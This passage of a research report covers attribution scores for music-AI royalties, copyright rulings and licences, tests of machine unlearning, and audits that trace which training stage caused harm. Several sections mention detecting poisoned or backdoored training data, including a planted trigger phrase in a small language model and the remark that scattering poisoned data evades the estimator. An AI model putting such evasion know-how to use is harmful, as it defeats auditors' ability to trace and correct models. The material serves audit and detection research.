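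It may still be a good test of infringement. Copyright protects a work's particular expression but not its ideas or general style, so a song can influence an output without giving its owner any claim to that output. To collect royalties for such influence, owners would need a contract, a new law, or a successful claim that copying their songs for training was itself unlawful.

### Who would get the money

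Deng and colleagues simulated royalties for the 500 generated TheoryTab pieces to see how the payment rules affect inequality. The table shows the percentage of royalties that went to the top 1% of training pieces.

| Training pieces paid per output | Equal shares | Proportional to score | Weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 14.7% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 13.7% |
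| 500 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% |

Much of this inequality follows from the number of payments. With 500 outputs, at most 500 of the 28,000 training excerpts can earn anything if each output pays only one. If each output pays 500 excerpts, there are 250,000 payments, or about nine per excerpt. In that case, weighting payments by rank gives the top 1% about four times as much as equal shares would. The simulation measures inequality between excerpts, but a record company owns thousands of songs, so income could be far more concentrated among owners than the table suggests.

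### Whether the scores are good enough to pay people

In July 2026, Ma, Deng and Chris Donahue, another of the paper's authors, helped to write a much less optimistic analysis. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, asked when a creator should receive a royalty and when a fixed fee. Their answer depends on how informative the attribution score is and how much the creator dislikes unpredictable income:

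royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion

The royalty rate must be between 0 and 1. Informativeness is the average change in a creator's true contribution when the measured score rises by one unit. If measurement error is purely random, informativeness lies between 0 (a useless score) and 1 (a perfect one). If informativeness is 0.05 and risk aversion is 2, the royalty should be 2.5% of the revenue that the scores attribute to the creator, with a fixed fee making up the rest of her pay.

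The formula assumes that someone wants payments to follow contributions. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their basic model, a platform that only maximises profit would always choose a fixed fee, because with a royalty it would have to compensate creators for the risk.

They then measured informativeness by removing whole catalogues and retraining. They tested two attribution methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK, on an audio-generating model using 22 artists' catalogues. At most one artist's scores were precise enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee. They also tested TRAK and LoGra on 100 TheoryTab artists, using the same type of model as in *Computational Copyright*, and no artist's scores were precise enough. Closing half of the gap between current and perfect attribution would take a signal 25 to 40 times stronger relative to the noise.

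The two papers reach different conclusions partly because Zhang and colleagues looked at the size of the scores as well as their order. EKFAC and D-TRAK ranked creators about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. Dividing each score by the total, as in the $100 example, would cancel an error that multiplied everyone's score by the same amount, but not errors that differ between creators. For six of the 22 artists, EKFAC's scores tended to move in the opposite direction to the artists' true contributions.

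Another difficulty is that some training excerpts score highly for almost every output, as Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in four versions of two audio generators in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*. This shared influence accounted for 6% to 13% of the variation in LoGra's scores and 2% to 4% in those from TRAK's standard version, compared with 0.2% by chance. It wasn't only measurement error, because when Han and colleagues removed the excerpts that TRAK ranked highest for shared influence and retrained, the outputs as a whole became less likely than after a random removal. The owners of such excerpts may deserve payment, but it wouldn't depend on what users generated, so it would be closer to a licence fee than to a royalty for a particular song.

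The platform would also control most of the evidence, since it holds the training songs and the model, calculates the scores, and pays out the money. Deng and colleagues argue that regulators would have to require access to the model, because nobody can work out the scores by listening to its outputs. Scores that determine payments give people a reason to manipulate them, so Zhang and colleagues suggest oversight by auditors or collecting societies, which gather royalties for musicians.

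One way to avoid scoring every song is to use an algorithm that credits a few training examples and guarantees that each uncredited one had no significant influence. Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024) studied such algorithms in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*. A developer using one would need permission only for the credited works. But the paper's results cover classification, and a music generator may depend a little on thousands of songs.

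In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider influence estimates too unreliable to base royalties on. Most of them work for the music AI company Neutune. Their generator takes recordings as prompts and logs which ones it used. When they replaced the recording that set an instrument's sound, the output's timbre followed the new recording. The log is a firm basis for paying the owners of the recordings used as prompts, but it doesn't measure what the training songs contributed.

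A simpler option is to put a fixed percentage of revenue into a pool and divide it among musicians according to catalogue size or ordinary streams. This would meet Deng and colleagues' main objection to one-time licences, because payments would still grow with the platform. It would not reward the songs that helped the model most, but current scores can't reliably identify those songs either.

### Copyright law and music licences in late 2026

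Deng and colleagues cite the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, reportedly the largest payout in US copyright history, as evidence that AI companies need a better way to pay for training data. But the case depended on how Anthropic got the books. As Kochetkov (2026) explains in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. The ruling therefore gives a developer that buys its books no reason to pay royalties. Whether training is fair use remains an open question, though, because another US court rejected that defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, partly because it recognised a market for licensing training data.

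On 31 July 2026, the Munich regional court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German collecting society, against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training, memorising them in the model and offering that model to the public, and also through its outputs. It rejected Suno's fair use defence after applying US law to the training. The judgment is not final. laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno must disclose its profits, but that the court has not settled damages. Measures of similarity and influence can both detect the kind of song covered by the memorisation finding. The finding on training doesn't depend on what the model later produces, so it could also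 support payment for less audible influence.

Licences are becoming more common while the lawsuits continue. In September, *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reported that Suno had begun training on licensed music after settling with Warner Music Group. Later that month, Sony and Universal sued Suno, alleging that it had found a roundabout way to train its newest models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Other developers have avoided the dispute by choosing their data carefully. For example, the larger Stable Audio 3 models were trained on licensed music and Creative Commons recordings (*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues write that existing licences usually set flat fees for whole catalogues or genres.

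A licence doesn't ensure that musicians are paid. In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* describes the suit as a claim under the union's collective agreement. Generative Content ID would have the same problem, because it identifies influential songs, but contracts would still determine how the label, songwriter and performer divide the money.

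No jurisdiction appears to require payment by attribution. Kochetkov reviewed 40 laws, rulings and policy documents issued between 2019 and June 2026, mainly from the EU and the United States but also from the UK, China and international bodies. None creates a general duty for developers even to acknowledge to authors that their works were used in training. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which can help owners find out whether a developer used their work but not how much it contributed. Authors' societies have proposed that EU law require payment when a work has influenced an output, but Han and colleagues note that the criteria for establishing such influence have yet to be specified.

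## Checking that data was deleted and tracing responsibility

A customer has no easy way to check a company's claim that it has removed her data from its model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that none of the many published unlearning methods lets users audit the procedure, and that users can't determine from the model's parameters whether their data was removed.

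Researchers usually test deletion with a membership inference attack, a program that queries a model and guesses whether a given example was in its training set. The attack relies on models' tendency to be more confident about examples they trained on. If the attack can't pick out the deleted examples, the deletion seems to have worked. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) argue in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that this conclusion is often wrong. NeurIPS published the final version in 2025 as *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*.

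### Why a simple membership test misleads

The attack makes mistakes, and it gives some examples a high probability of being training data whether or not the model trained on them. Tu and his co-authors illustrate this with six examples, A to F. Suppose each is one person's record, and a company retrains its model without any of them, which is perfect deletion. The attack still assigns each record a probability of having been in the original training data: 0.7 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.3 for C, 0.1 for D, 0.6 for E and 0.8 for F. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classifies A, E and F as deleted on request and the other three as never in the data.

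If A, B and C asked, the attack is right about only A and D, or 33% of the six people. If D, E and F asked, it is right about four, or 67%. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who asked.

The problem also appeared in their experiments on photographs. When they trained models without added privacy protection, doing nothing got a better score based on a plain attack than all six approximate unlearning methods they tried.

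### The unlearning game

Tu and colleagues replace the simple test with a game, borrowed from cryptography, between the company and an attacker. The game randomly divides a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. The company trains a model on the retain and forget sets, but not the test set, then uses its unlearning method to remove the forget set.

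A hidden coin toss decides whether the attacker sees examples from the forget set or the test set. The attacker can query the updated model but doesn't know how the data was divided. It wins if it correctly guesses which set the examples came from.

Since anyone can win half the time by guessing, the score doesn't use the raw winning rate. It uses the attacker's advantage:

advantage = | average over all divisions of [P("forget" when shown forget examples) − P("forget" when shown test examples)] |

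unlearning quality = 1 − the largest advantage any efficient attacker can achieve

A fully retrained model scores exactly 1. Every division of the data can be paired with one in which the forget and test sets are swapped. The retrained model was trained on neither set, so it is the same for both divisions. An attacker that always guesses that person E is in the forget set therefore gains when E is in that set and loses equally when E is in the test set.

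Trying every division would take too long, so the practical version, called the SWAP test, uses one division and its mirror image. In the six-person example, the retrained model gives differences of −1/3 and +1/3, which cancel. Suppose a careless deletion method leaves traces that raise the attack's probability by 0.2 for each deleted person. If A, B and C asked for deletion, the attack labels all three of them "forget", along with two of the other three, a difference of 1/3. If D, E and F asked, it labels two of them and one of the others "forget", again a difference of 1/3. The advantage is therefore 1/3 and the quality is 0.67. The simple test would have missed the traces when D, E and F asked, because it is right 67% of the time for both models.

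The score also fits the ε guarantee that fair unlearning relies on. Tu and his co-authors proved that a method with that guarantee has a quality of at least

4(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) − 1

where δ is the small constant in the guarantee. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, the quality is at least 0.90. Once ε exceeds about 1.1, the formula promises nothing. Their main experiments on privacy used values of 50 and above, so they don't test the bound. A smaller experiment with a linear model is more useful. As ε fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the measured advantage fell from 0.010 to 0.003, compared with 0.002 for retraining.

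### How the unlearning methods ranked

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and deleted a tenth of the training data. The table gives the unlearning quality of each method on the full dataset and on a tenth of it.

| Method | What it does | Full dataset | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again without the deleted data | 0.993 | 0.999 |
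| SSD | Weakens parameters that matter mostly to the deleted data | 0.928 | 0.975 |
| Fisher forgetting | Adds noise, mainly to parameters that the remaining data need least | 0.791 | 0.751 |
| SalUn | Changes only the parameters most sensitive to the deleted data | 0.748 | 0.476 |
| NegGrad | Trains in reverse on the deleted data | 0.656 | 0.124 |
| Final-layer retraining | Resets and retrains the last layer | 0.634 | 0.340 |
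| Final-layer fine-tuning | Continues training the last layer | 0.634 | 0.131 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that a company can choose a method using a small experiment that takes little compute, because the ranking stays mostly the same. The top three methods keep their ranks here, but NegGrad rises from last place to fourth. In another test, with 40% of the training data deleted, SSD fell behind both Fisher forgetting and SalUn.

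A score of 0.634 may be little better than ignoring the deletion request. In a related experiment, a company that deleted nothing still scored 0.587, partly because today's attacks are weak. Stronger attacks can only lower a method's score, so a low score is good evidence that deletion failed, but a high score means only that the known attacks failed.

An average can also hide a failure that matters greatly to one person. If a company deletes 1,000 people's data and an attacker can still recognise ten of them with certainty, an attack applied to one record at a time has an advantage of only 0.01. The quality is then 0.99, even though each of those ten people has a right to erasure. The game can give sensitive records more weight, but the experiments weighted all records equally.

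The game tests a method but can't show that the company used it. A company could score well with SSD in an audit and never run it when a customer asks for deletion. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* therefore treats deletion as a security problem and defines cryptographically what the company's system must guarantee. Even a valid proof of deletion would not rule out a hidden copy of the old model.

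### Which stage of training caused the harm

An auditor who finds that a model behaves badly also has to ask who caused this. Developers usually build a model in stages, such as general pretraining, fine-tuning on specialised data, and alignment with human preferences, and different companies may carry out different stages. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, which Ma co-wrote, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask how the finished model would have behaved without one of these stages.

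Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a medical model for a hospital, and the finished model misreads 12% of X-rays. Without the fine-tuning stage, but with every other stage unchanged, it would misread 7%. The effect of the fine-tuning stage is therefore a 5 percentage point increase in the error rate.

This measures causation but doesn't determine legal fault. For example, the hospital may have supplied mislabelled images, or the contractor may have warned that the model wasn't ready. The effects of the stages also may not add up to the total effect. If an error appears only when two stages combine, skipping either one prevents it, so each stage counts as having the full effect.

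### Following a skipped step through training

Retraining the model without each stage would answer the question directly, but at great cost. Zhang and her co-authors' estimator instead uses records of the original training run. Each step of that run updates the parameters θ and a velocity v, which accumulates recent gradients:

new v = μv + G + λθ

new θ = θ − η × (new v)

G is the gradient on the current batch of data. The momentum μ sets how much of the old velocity carries over, the weight decay λ pulls parameters towards zero, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

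If a step had not happened, θ and v would have kept their earlier values. The records therefore give the exact difference that the step made at first, Δθ and Δv. The estimator then carries this difference through every later step:

new Δv = μΔv + (H + λ)Δθ

new Δθ = Δθ − η × (new Δv)

H is the Hessian of the loss on that later step's batch.

For example, a one-parameter model has μ = 0.5, η = 0.1, H = 1 and λ = 0. Its velocity starts at zero and a step has a gradient of 2, so Δv is 2 and Δθ is −0.2. One step later, Δv is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8 and Δθ is −0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.28. Over the next two steps, Δθ becomes −0.292 and then −0.269. Momentum makes the effect grow at first, but further training begins to undo it.

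At the end of training, the estimator multiplies the remaining Δθ by the gradient of the behaviour the auditor cares about and adds up the results for all the steps in a stage. The auditor can reuse the stored differences for any new test case. Because the estimator requires a gradient of the behaviour, the experiments measure the log-likelihood of an answer instead of an error rate.

The method assumes that the real and hypothetical training runs stay close. Zhang and colleagues proved that the possible error grows with the square of the stage's initial changes, and exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Late stages are therefore easier to judge than early ones. This is a problem for accountability, because pretraining comes first and affects every later stage.

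### How the estimates compared with retraining

In one test on handwritten digits, the researchers removed every 4 from the training data and then inserted a single 4 at one step. The estimator correctly gave that step a large positive score for its effect on recognising 4s. It also gave negative scores to steps that used mislabelled images. When the researchers cut the learning rate tenfold partway through training, the scores of the later steps fell, as they should.

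For a stricter check, they trained models in three stages, retrained them with one stage skipped, and compared the estimates with the actual changes on individual test examples. They made the same comparison for DVEmb, an earlier method that traces individual training examples and assumes a simpler form of training. The table gives the correlations.

| Dataset | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
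|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| CelebA (faces) | New estimator | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | New estimator | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays | New estimator | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These results are much better than those of the music attribution methods, although predicting the effect of a whole stage is a different task from dividing credit among thousands of songs. On digits, the two methods performed almost equally, with average correlations of 0.946 and 0.942.

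The researchers also looked for the stages of training that produced unwanted associations. In CelebA, hair colour is linked to gender, so a model trained to recognise blond hair may rely on gender. They divided training into ten stages and scored each one's contribution to predicting gender. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, while skipping the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. Results on CivilComments, where toxicity is linked to mentions of race, gender and religion, followed the same pattern. Eight of the ten stages there had positive scores, so skipping almost any three might have reduced the association. The increase after skipping the two negative-scoring stages is more convincing evidence for the scores.

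The estimator exposed poisoned images fairly well when the researchers concentrated them in a few batches, but it did worse when they scattered the images evenly through training. Someone who wants to avoid blame could therefore spread the damage out. The method also covers only one family of training rules, and developers of large language models commonly use others, such as Adam. Zhang and her co-authors say that its use on large models remains an open question. They warn against treating the scores as "definitive evidence of individual fault", since a stage may reflect other people's earlier choices about data and labels. They recommend the method as "one component of a broader audit practice".

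### Whether attribution scores can serve as evidence

Scores that are too noisy to divide royalties would be a poor basis for a finding against a company. One concern is that the scores depend on settings that the person running the method has to choose. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the first large study of this problem, tested common methods, including TRAK and LoGra, on images and text. In one case, raising the constant used to make the Hessian invertible, from 0.0001 to 0.01, tripled the scores' agreement with retraining. Scores from a model saved after five passes through the data were the best for handwritten digits but poor for photographs.

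Finding the best settings normally requires retraining hundreds or thousands of models, which attribution is supposed to avoid. Wang and colleagues found a way to choose the constant without retraining, and it worked well across several methods and datasets. Choosing the other settings without retraining is still an unsolved problem. In a dispute, two experts could each pick defensible settings and blame different data, so they should have to commit to their settings before they see the results.

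Simpler tools may also work better than attribution methods. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on practical tasks for language models in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that Ma helped to develop. No method was best at every task. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, an attribution method called LESS scored 0.70 with a one-billion-parameter model, while WildGuard, a classifier that simply reads the text, scored 0.83.

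They then added examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. LESS's score fell to 0.52 and EKFAC's fell from 0.57 to 0.31, while WildGuard's barely changed, at 0.82. The attribution methods failed to distinguish the refusals from the unsafe examples they resembled. An auditor who relied on these methods could blame the supplier who tried to make the model safer.

Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues altered names in the training data so that matching words alone would not identify the relevant examples. With the same one-billion-parameter model, LESS placed 50% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 31% for a keyword search and 38% for a comparison of the model's internal representations. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the best attribution method and the representation comparison both reached 63%.

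A third problem is that a score can look accurate for the wrong reason. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026), an independent researcher outside Ma's group, released BehaviorTrace, a test for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training reinforces those that earn high rewards. Nautiyal taught a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short round of ordinary training introduced the link, and bonus rewards early in reinforcement learning strengthened it. The cause was known from a closely matched earlier experiment, in which removing the rewarded responses reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random ones had no effect.

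Nautiyal then tested how well several attribution methods found the rewarded responses, and added a control that ranked training steps by gradient size without considering the behaviour. The table gives the share of top-ranked responses that were correct in three runs with different random seeds.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
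| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient size alone beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. This form of reinforcement learning changes the model only when responses to the same prompt earn different rewards, and the planted bonus created such differences. The methods had found the steps where the model was learning something, rather than the responses that led it to learn "QZXBT". Among the early steps where the model was learning, none of the methods did noticeably better than chance.

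Scoring each response separately didn't give stable results either. For one trained model, a measure on which 0.5 is chance was 0.62 with one set of generated responses and 0.53 with another. Nautiyal did find a consistent signal in the gradients of the trigger word itself, so more precise methods may work. The study covered one small model and one artificial behaviour, and did not test Zhang and her co-authors' stage estimator. But without the gradient-size control, a result four times better than chance would have looked like strong evidence.

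### What an outside auditor would need

Many of these checks cannot be done through a public chat window. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, divides them into tests of a model's behaviour and tests of its parameters. Behavioural tests can work with queries alone, but even the unlearning game requires control over which data the company trains on.

| Check | Data | Models | Records |
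|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A random choice of forget and test sets, plus similar data for building attacks | Updated models from both halves of the SWAP test | Deletion requests, and the method and settings used for each |
| Responsibility of a stage | Training batches in their original order, and examples of the harm | Parameters throughout training, or at least the main checkpoints | Gradients, velocities, learning rates, momentum, weight decay and who ran each stage |
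| Influence of particular data | The training set and the outputs in dispute | The final model and earlier checkpoints | Attribution settings, random seeds and results from simple controls |

For the last two checks, the auditor would also need enough computing power to retrain some models and test the estimates. For deletion, the auditor would need to confirm that the model in use is the one the company updated.

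Full training records can be enormous. A model with a billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, and its velocity takes up another 4, so saving both at each of 100,000 steps would require 800 terabytes. Zhang and colleagues suggest reconstructing the path from major checkpoints when full records are missing, which adds further approximation.

Compressed records take much less computation if the company plans for them. Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, saved a compressed gradient for each example while fine-tuning a small set of added parameters. This lengthened training by 2.6% for a one-billion-parameter model and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. Nautiyal presents such records as a possible audit trail under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, which requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs. But that duty covers logs from a system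 in use, so it does not clearly require developers to record training. The stored gradients were no better than gradient size or a simple similarity measure at finding planted backdoors and mislabelled examples.

The company under investigation would normally produce all these records itself, so it could leave out a stage or alter a log. An auditor could ask for the records during training, before anyone knows which stage will matter. The auditor could later rerun a random sample of training steps to check whether they lead from one saved checkpoint to the next.
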